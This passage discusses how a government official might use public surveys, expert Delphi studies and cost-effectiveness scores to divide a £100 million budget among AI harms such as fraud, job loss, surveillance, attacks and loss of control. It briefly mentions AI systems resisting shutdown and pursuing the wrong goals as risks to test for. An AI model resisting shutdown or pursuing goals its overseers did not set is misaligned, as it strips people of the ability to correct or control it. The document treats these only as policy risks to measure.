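Researchers can rarely repeat the Swiss test because they need to know what information people had when they decided. Hainmueller and colleagues point out that anyone can see which candidate wins or which product sells, but not which features were responsible. AI makes this harder because people seldom vote or pay to change one harm at a time. Someone who votes for a party that promises tougher AI laws may mainly care about its health policy.

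A referendum on a single AI measure would be more useful. Suppose a town votes on whether to ban police from using AI to recognise faces. The result would show whether most voters preferred a ban, but some would be voting about crime and others about their trust in the police. It also wouldn't show how many extra frauds or job losses they would accept to reduce surveillance. To estimate an exchange rate, researchers would need many votes on measures with different effects, as the Swiss voted on thousands of applicants. Local votes also can't cover harms that no town can prevent alone, such as loss of control.

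People make choices about AI harms more often as consumers and workers. A customer might pay £3 a month extra for a phone service that blocks scam calls, and a worker might accept lower pay for a job that AI is less likely to replace. But these choices mostly reflect how much people want to protect themselves. They also depend on income and on whether people understand what they are getting. A customer who wants less surveillance for everyone may not pay for a private chatbot, because one purchase won't reduce the surveillance of other people.

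Donations can reflect concern for others. The official could copy Cavaillé and colleagues by offering survey respondents a chance to win £100 and letting them divide it among charities that help fraud victims, retrain workers and research AI safety. If their survey answers didn't predict their donations, that would be some reason to doubt the answers. But Ruth might give nothing to AI safety research because she doubts the charity is effective or thinks taxpayers should fund the research.

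The closest test might be a small binding vote. The official could set aside £1 million, let a random sample of the public choose between two projects, and check whether a survey of similar people predicted the result. The survey and the ballot would have to describe the projects in the same way. The comparison would test whether people choose differently when real money depends on their choice, though they might be more careful with £100 million.

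### The evidence for each method

The evidence for the five methods varies in kind as well as strength, and very little of it comes from AI.

| Method | Reliability | Agreement with other methods | Prediction of behaviour | Evidence from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likert importance scale | Researchers have done little testing in general surveys about AI | Separates items less clearly than forced choices do | Strength of support predicts political donations, but less well than quadratic votes do | Comparisons with forced choices, but none with behaviour |
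| Best-worst scaling | Good over six months among people who said their attitudes hadn't changed | Close to point allocation, less close to choice experiments | Tests in customer research | The six-month reliability study |
| Discrete choice experiment | About 80% of people make the same choice when they see a question twice | Less close to direct questions about importance | Relative effects were close to those in Swiss votes, but overall support was too high | Comparisons with ratings, but none with behaviour |
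| Budget allocation | Average shares moved by about 15 points after a discussion, with no comparison group | Point allocation is close to best-worst scaling | Quadratic votes predict political donations better than ratings do; this doesn't test points or project budgets | The movement in shares after discussions |
| Contingent valuation | Separate groups in Middleborough gave similar values before and after news coverage | Averages 89% of values inferred from behaviour, but varies by good | No significant difference from the vote in six of seven referendum studies | None |

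## Turning survey results into a safety budget

The official still has £100 million to divide. With weights from the public and estimates of what each programme would achieve, the natural rule is to fund the programme with the highest public weight times expected risk reduction per pound. Suppose two programmes each cost £10 million:

| Programme | Public weight on the harm | Expected reduction in the harm | Score |
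|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 40 | 1% | 0.4 |
| Job loss | 20 | 4% | 0.8 |

The jobs programme comes first. The public gives job loss only half the weight, but the money goes four times as far.

"Expected" means averaged over the ways a programme might turn out. A retraining scheme with an even chance of cutting job losses by 8% or achieving nothing has an expected reduction of 4%. If a programme reduces several harms, the official adds up the scores. Securing bank accounts might cut attacks (weight 25) by 1% and fraud (weight 10) by 2%, for a total score of 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.45.

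Each score applies only to the next £10 million. A second £10 million for retraining might reach people who benefit less from it and cut job losses by a further 1.5%, which scores 0.3. Loss of control would then have the highest score, at 0.4. The official keeps giving money to whichever programme has the highest score until the £100 million runs out, so the budget will usually be split among several harms.

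### Weights for stated changes

The rule works only if the weight and the percentage refer to the same change. If people gave job loss 20 points with 60,000 job losses in mind, the 4% has to be 4% of 60,000. The official therefore needs swing weights, which measure the value of moving each harm between two stated levels.

The weights come from the earlier choice experiment. Across the full range of its levels, cutting the yearly chance of an attack from 5% to 2% was worth 1.5 in V, and cutting job losses from 120,000 to 60,000 was worth 0.6. Scaled to add up to 100, the weights are about 71 for attacks and 29 for jobs. Suppose £10 million would either lower the chance of an attack by 0.03 percentage points, which is 1% of the range for attacks, or prevent 2,400 job losses, which is 4% of the range for jobs. Multiplying each weight by its percentage gives scores of about 0.7 for attacks and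 1.1 for jobs, so jobs come first.

Now suppose an analyst describes the same jobs programme, also accurately, as preventing 2% of all 120,000 job losses. Multiplying the weight of 29 by 2% gives about 0.6, so the official would fund the attacks programme by mistake. The 2% would have been the right figure to use if the weight had been for all 120,000 job losses.

Participatory value evaluation can also supply swing weights, since respondents choose between projects with stated effects. A quicker method is to ask for the weights directly. Ruth sees a worse and a better level for each harm and picks the improvement she wants most, which gets 100 points. She then scores the other improvements against it. She may react to the words "job loss" and ignore the figures. To check for this, the official can double the range of job losses for half the sample. That half's weight on jobs should rise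 substantially relative to the other harms, and roughly double if they value each job equally.

Importance ratings and ordinary best-worst lists can't supply swing weights because they don't specify how much each risk would change. When people divide a budget among risks, their answers already reflect their guesses about how effective the spending would be. Asking what people would pay for a stated reduction in risk gives the right kind of answer, but in separate surveys the amounts vary too little with the size of the reduction.

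### What each programme would achieve

The public can't supply the other factor in the rule, which is how effective the spending would be. For fraud, analysts can estimate this from crime records, pilot schemes and evaluations of earlier programmes. *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guide to assessing public spending, tells civil servants to use such evaluations and then lower their estimates of benefits, because appraisals tend to be too optimistic. Loss of control has no comparable record. Jones's calculation, for example, relied on an assumption about effectiveness.

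The survey of 272 specialists in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* looks like a possible source. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. They judged how severe the harm from each of 24 AI risks would be between 2025 and 2030, in two scenarios. In one, governments and companies carried on as before. In the other, they made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table gives the average probability of a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, for five of the risks:

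| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 22% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18% | 11% |
| Competitive pressure to release unsafe systems | 17% | 7% |
| AI pursuing the wrong goals | 17% | 9% |

MIT's *AI Priority Risk View* ranks the risks by how much these efforts lower their average severity. It doesn't show where money does the most good, because the specialists never considered what the efforts would cost, which could be £10 million or £10 billion. The researchers kept the description short because they worried that a figure would sway the answers, and they acknowledge that specialists may have imagined different policies. The efforts were also those of governments and companies in general, whereas an official controls one budget in one country.

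A large fall doesn't necessarily mean a risk is easy to reduce, either, because the risks that started highest had the most room to fall. Dangerous capabilities and competitive pressure both fell by about 10 percentage points, but that cut the first by nearly half and the second by well over half.

The severity ratings also contain value judgements. To place different harms on one scale, the researchers had to decide, for example, how many deaths were as bad as systematic voter suppression. If the official multiplied a fall in severity by the public's weights, the budget would reflect the specialists' values as well as the public's.

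The study is still useful for listing candidates. Even with pragmatic efforts, the specialists put the chance of catastrophe above 10% for five risks, including weapons and cyberattacks, and inequality and unemployment. Average severity fell for all 24 risks, so the specialists apparently didn't consider any of them hopeless. The researchers suggest a separate Delphi study on how well particular measures work. The official could ask its participants how spending an extra £10 million a year on testing whether AI systems resist shutdown would change the chance of losing control.

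### When rough numbers are enough

Estimates from such a study would probably vary widely, but the official may not need a precise figure. They can use what the Green Book calls a switching value, the value at which an assumption would change the decision. With a weight of 40, the loss-of-control programme has to reduce the risk by more than 2% to beat the jobs programme's 0.8. The official can ask specialists whether a reduction of more than 2% is plausible, which is easier to answer than exactly how large it would be.

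The same calculation shows how accurate the survey has to be. If the loss-of-control programme achieves only 1%, it would come first only if people gave loss of control more than four times the weight of job loss. Surveys could put that ratio anywhere between one and three without changing the decision.

Suppose instead that specialists' estimates run from 0.3% to 3%. The score then runs from 0.12 to 1.2, and a better survey of the public wouldn't settle which programme should come first. The next pound would be better spent on research into what works. Better weights could matter more for fraud and job loss, where analysts may know the effects to within about a fifth.

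### Matching survey results to decisions

A survey that can't provide weights may still help with another decision:

| Survey result | Decision it can inform | Misuse to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Importance or concern ratings | Which harms to investigate, and whether worry is growing | Dividing money in proportion to ratings |
| Best-worst scores | Which of many harms to put on a shortlist | Treating twice the score as worth twice the money |
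| Exchange rates | How much weight each harm gets when the official compares programmes | Applying them to changes far larger or smaller than those in the survey |
| Willingness to pay | Whether a package is worth its cost | Adding up sums from separate surveys |
| Budget shares | Whether the public would support a planned division | Using shares as weights |

Ratings and best-worst scores belong at the start of the process. If concern about AI-generated evidence in court doubled within a year, the official would have a reason to look into it, but that wouldn't justify spending any particular sum. The ranking of statements that the Collective Intelligence Project produced with OpenAI is useful in a similar way. With 24 risks, as in the Delphi study, a best-worst survey could find the eight or so that people rank highest, and a choice experiment could then focus on those. The official should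 keep any risk that specialists consider grave, even if it ranks low, because respondents may not have heard of it.

Exchange rates suit multi-criteria decision analysis, in which analysts score each option against several criteria, multiply the scores by weights and add the results. The UK government's *Use of MCDA in options appraisal of economic cases* recommends the technique for criteria that are hard to compare, some measured in numbers and others described in words, and for decisions that may have to reflect several groups' views. The five AI harms fit that description. The guidance is mainly for the stage at which officials narrow a long list of options.

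The next stage usually requires values in pounds. A cost-benefit analysis can include willingness to pay for a whole package directly in its sum of benefits. A choice experiment that includes a household cost can serve both stages.

Budget shares come last, as a check on the finished plan. If the average respondent gives surveillance £5 million and the official plans to spend £30 million, the official should be able to explain the difference, perhaps by showing that the money would achieve more than respondents assumed. If the plan is close to the average, the official can tell Parliament that the plan has some public support. That support is weaker than an electoral mandate, since respondents never had to defend their choices or live with cuts elsewhere.

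### What government rules allow

The UK government's 2026 guidance lets civil servants use surveys to value harms only when robust data on behaviour are unavailable, and warns that survey answers are often biased or inconsistent. Officials start with market prices. If there is no reliable price, they look for broadly agreed values from earlier research or infer a value from behaviour, such as how much more people pay for houses near green space. The condition for using surveys is easy to meet for loss of control over AI but harder to meet for fraud, because people already buy some protection against fraud.

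The government itself relies on surveys. The Department of Health and Social Care uses them to value a year of life in good health, and HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* explains how to run surveys that value costs and benefits with no market price.

When nobody can value a benefit in pounds, officials can calculate how much it would have to be worth to justify its cost. Suppose a £40 million programme lowers the chance of losing control of AI this decade from 20 in 1,000 to 18 in 1,000. The programme costs about £1.43 for each of 28 million households, so it is worthwhile if the average household values the reduction at more than that. Survey respondents can judge whether the reduction is worth more than £1.43 to them much more easily than they can give its exact value, although many might agree to pay that amount for anything that sounds worthwhile.

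The Green Book also counts only benefits to UK residents. A programme that made a worldwide catastrophe less likely would therefore get credit for UK residents' lives but not for lives elsewhere, however much survey respondents valued them. When choosing between programmes, officials must consider risks, effects on different groups and benefits without a price, as well as the ratio of benefits to costs. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 one year on* describes this as a change from basing decisions on a single number.

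American agencies follow Circular A-4, the guidance on regulatory analysis from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025) reports that OMB revised the circular in 2023, then rescinded the revision in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version. That version is more favourable to surveys than the British guidance. In a passage that the Bureau of Land Management reprinted in *Office of Management and Budget Guidance on the Use of Stated Preference* (2013), OMB says that federal agencies have used surveys widely, partly because they can cover goods that are hard to study through behaviour. Its examples include contingent valuation, conjoint analysis and "risk-tradeoff analysis". An American official could therefore include a choice experiment on AI harms in a regulatory analysis, but would have to defend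 its quality.

### Safety standards and what they cost

Some surveys measure how safe people think AI should be rather than which harm they would reduce first. The 2025 Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA), described in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026), covered 933 Australians and found that 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the chance of dying is about 1 in 30 million per flight. By Noetel's calculation, expert forecasts put the risk from AI at least 4,000 times higher.

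A standard can settle whether to allow something at all. If Parliament set a limit on the chance that a released AI system would help someone build a biological weapon, a regulator could block any system over the limit without knowing how people weigh attacks against fraud. People might weigh attacks more heavily than fraud whether both risks are tolerable or neither is, so an exchange rate can't settle whether to allow the system. A standard can also apply to every neighbourhood or user, which protects people whose risk would be hidden by an average.

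But a standard doesn't help divide a budget that is too small to meet it. If all five harms exceed the limit, all five are unacceptable and the official still has only £100 million. Meeting the standard for one harm may use up the money for the rest. Suppose it costs £40 million to cut the yearly chance of a major attack from 5% to 4%, and each further percentage point costs twice as much as the one before. Getting from 5% to 1% would cost £600 million. The respondents who wanted aviation-level safety didn't see costs like these. Lee Thomas, who ran the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), said in EPA Journal's *Environmental Risk* (1987) that the last 5% of pollution control is usually the hardest and most expensive, and that the money might do more good elsewhere.

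The comparison with aviation is also less precise than it sounds, because AI has no obvious equivalent of a flight. If people held a billion conversations a day with chatbots, and each had a 1 in 30 million chance of causing a death, about 12,000 people would die each year, compared with about 150 in commercial aviation. To keep deaths to aviation's level, an official would need to set a standard about 80 times stricter per conversation.

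In other survey questions, respondents did have to weigh safety against other benefits. Noetel reports that 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and that even a 50-year delay had majority support. Half would refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. Because these trade-offs have stated amounts, they could inform a decision about how fast to let AI develop, though not about how to divide money between fraud and job loss. People who support a delay may also have little idea which medicines or jobs they would be giving up.

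### When experts and the public disagreed

The EPA faced the official's problem in the 1980s. Thomas asked a task force of about 75 managers and experts to compare 31 environmental problems, from pesticides to global warming, on the grounds that limited money should perhaps go to the greatest risks first. The result was *Unfinished Business*, published in February 1987. Frederick Allen, a member of the task force, set its rankings beside polls from 1984 to 1986 in the EPA Journal:

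| Problem | EPA experts | The public |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and hazardous waste | Medium or low risk | High (1st of 15) |
| Accidents at chemical plants | Medium or low risk | High (3rd) |
| Pesticides on food | High or medium risk | Medium (7th) |
| Indoor air pollution | High risk to health | Low (10th) |
| Global warming | High risk to nature and property, low risk to health | Low (15th) |

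The agency's priorities, and the laws it enforced, were closer to the public's list than to the experts'. Allen gave several reasons for the disagreement. The public had less information, but it was also answering a broader question, which included whether people chose to face a risk, whether they could control it and whether it was fair. The experts had left these out. Hazardous waste was a serious danger in some places, but few people lived close to it, so the national total was small. In the polls, 76% called chemical waste disposal one of the most serious problems, while only 16% thought toxic waste was close enough to threaten their own health. Many people were apparently worried about others, or about where the next site would be.

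The task force ranked cancer, other illnesses, damage to nature and damage to property separately, and never tried to weigh them against each other. A survey of the public could have been most useful for that comparison, but general polls about what was "serious" couldn't show how people would weigh one kind of harm against another.

The experts also measured the risk that remained after existing controls, so a low ranking could mean that a problem was minor or that the agency was dealing with it well. According to a summary on the campaign site EJnet, *Unfinished Business* acknowledged that the agency's attention may have kept some of the risks low. If fraud looks small to the official because an existing £40 million programme works, moving that money to a bigger risk could bring the frauds back. The allocation rule avoids this mistake as long as analysts estimate what a change in spending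 would do.

Thomas expected comparisons of risk to influence budgets more in future, but not to determine them, because the EPA also had to consider its legal duties, costs and the available technology. *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems* (Morgenstern, 1987) listed further obstacles, including political pressure, bureaucratic habits and poor data. William Reilly later asked the EPA Science Advisory Board to review the rankings and examine strategies for reducing the major risks.

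The public's low ranking of global warming is a reason not to rely on polls alone. Allen thought that people ranked it last because it was unfamiliar, lay far in the future and had no obvious culprit. Much of this could apply to loss of control of AI in 2026. But one case doesn't show that experts are usually right about new dangers, and specialists disagree far more about AI than the task force's tidy categories suggest.

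### Informing people before they rank

Florig, Morgan and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed a method that gives members of the public much of the information the EPA's experts had. They wanted their method, described in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)* (2001), to replace exercises in which organisers described each risk differently and nobody checked whether the rankings were reproducible.

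Participants receive a summary sheet for each risk. Every sheet lists the same attributes in the same order, such as expected deaths, the worst plausible event and how much control people have over their exposure. Participants first rank the risks individually. They then rank the attributes by importance, and the organisers calculate the ranking of risks that this implies. Someone who ranked fraud first but said that deaths matter most has to consider whether to change one of those rankings. The group then discusses the risks and agrees on a ranking. Finally, each participant ranks the risks again in private and can disagree with the group.

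Morgan, DeKay and colleagues (2001), in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)*, tested the method on 218 risk managers, who ranked health and safety risks at an invented school. Their direct rankings were reasonably consistent with those calculated from the attributes. Individuals and groups produced similar rankings even when they disagreed about which attributes mattered, and most participants were satisfied with the process. Consistency and agreement were lower for a set of risks the researchers called high-variance. The official would have to find out whether this is also true of AI harms.

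Risk managers are used to such material, but researchers have also tried the method on other people. *Evaluating an analytic-deliberative method for ranking environmental risks* (2010) describes a trial in China, where five groups of eight or nine people ranked ten environmental hazards. The US Department of Homeland Security adapted the method to compare cross-border threats as different as terrorism, drugs and invasive species, according to *Augmenting the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks*.

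The most relevant test for the official is *Examining the Effectiveness of Risk Elicitations* (2019), which compared deliberative rankings of homeland security risks with those from a nationally representative American survey. The deliberative rankings were better informed and showed less evidence of bias. However, people who spend most of a day discussing risks may differ from those who don't, and a few small groups can't represent a country. The official could use small groups to learn how information changes people's priorities, then give a large sample a shorter version of the same facts.

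The summary sheets would be hard to write for AI risks. Analysts can list the yearly number of frauds, but for loss of control they would have to give a wide range and admit that specialists disagree. Whoever chooses that range would have considerable influence over the ranking. Participants also rank whole risks, so the official would still have to find out which trade-offs they would accept. Analysts could adapt the method by writing a sheet for each £10 million programme, with its expected effects, and asking people to rank the programmes.

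### How far a budget should follow the public

The psychologist Paul Slovic and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein have long disagreed about what governments should do when the public and experts rank risks differently. Flynn's *Public Perception of Risk* describes an early study by Slovic and colleagues in which 40 members of the League of Women Voters and 15 experts assessed the risks of 30 activities and technologies. The League's members ranked nuclear power first and X-rays 22nd, while the experts ranked nuclear power 20th and X-rays 7th.

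Slovic argued in 1987 that experts mostly equate risk with expected deaths, while other people also care about dread, fairness, consent and danger to future generations. On this view, a government that budgets by the number of deaths makes a value judgement without admitting it.

Sunstein argued in *Risk and Reason* (2002) that much of the disagreement comes from mistakes. People judge a danger by how easily they can recall an example, and when a bad outcome is vivid enough, they hardly consider how unlikely it is. He and Timur Kuran had earlier described how a frightening story can spread until politicians feel they have to act, whether or not the danger is large. Sunstein wanted cost-benefit analysis and expert agencies to act as a check, since heavy government spending on a small but frightening risk leaves more people to die from less frightening ones.

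In 2006 Slovic, Dan Kahan and colleagues replied that people's fears often express their view of a good society. Someone who fears surveillance may be defending a belief about the proper limits of state power, and correcting her estimate of the number of cameras wouldn't address that belief. Sunstein responded that governments should respect people's values but not their factual errors, even if those errors have cultural causes.

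The allocation rule looks like a compromise because the public provides the weights and the experts estimate the effects. It handles the easy part of the dispute well. If Omar wants money spent on surveillance because he believes that every British street has AI cameras, the official can correct him and ask again. If he knows the figures and still considers surveillance a grave wrong, the official should count that judgment. Friedman found that Americans' spending priorities depended heavily on unfairness, not only on perceived deaths. This gives Slovic some support but doesn't refute Sunstein, because fear may have made the risks seem unfair.

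The division of labour breaks down where facts and values mix. Experts have to decide which outcomes to estimate, and if they count deaths and lost income but leave out humiliation, there is no estimate to multiply by the public's weight on humiliation. The public's weights can also reflect dread, which may be a considered judgement or a passing reaction to last week's news. The official can partly separate the two by giving a random half of the sample better information and repeating the survey after the news has faded. If a weight holds steady in both tests, the official has more reason to use it in the budget.

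Fear can itself be a harm. Allen pointed out that anxiety is real to the people who feel it and may lead them to stop using online banking or avoid a public square. That could justify some spending on a risk that experts consider small, though honest information might reduce the fear more cheaply than a large safety programme.

### Harms that fall on different people

A national average can also understate how much a harm matters to the few people who bear it. Suppose 5% of the population lives where the police use AI surveillance and gives surveillance a weight of 60 out of 100, while everyone else gives it 5. The average weight is 7.75. If £10 million would reduce surveillance by 5%, the programme scores about 0.39, just behind loss of control at 0.4 and far behind jobs at 0.8. It would score 3 if only the weights of people under surveillance were used.

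The official can't just adopt the weights of whoever suffers most. Call-centre workers might give job loss a weight of 60 and pensioners might give fraud the same, so every programme would come first for some group. But the official should see each group's weights before deciding, which a survey can provide if it includes enough people from each group. The survey should also ask people separately what they want for themselves and for the country. If the other 95% gave surveillance a low weight only because they expected never to experience it, their answers are weak evidence that they consider it acceptable for others. Allen asked a similar question about hazardous waste, whether a danger to relatively few people justified a generous share of the money, and thought the answer could be yes or no.

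Willingness to pay adds a second distortion, because people with more money can offer more. The Green Book contains a correction for income:

weight = (national median income / the group's median income)^1.3

For a group on half the national median income, the weight is 2^1.3, or about 2.46. If a household in that group would pay £20 to reduce fraud, the official can count it as about £49. If a household on twice the median income would pay £50, that counts as about £20. The UK government requires officials to show the unweighted figures as well. The American revision of 2023 also recommended such weights, but it is no longer in force. *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* (2025) reports that most of the nine peer reviewers considered the changes to distributional analysis ill-advised.

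Income weights wouldn't help the people under surveillance if their incomes were average. To protect them, the official could first set a limit, such as no AI surveillance of homes or places of worship, and then use the public's weights to divide the remaining money. British officials must also by law consider how their decisions affect equality for groups defined by characteristics such as race, religion and disability. If surveillance falls mainly on one of these groups, the official must consider that even if surveillance ranks last in the national survey.
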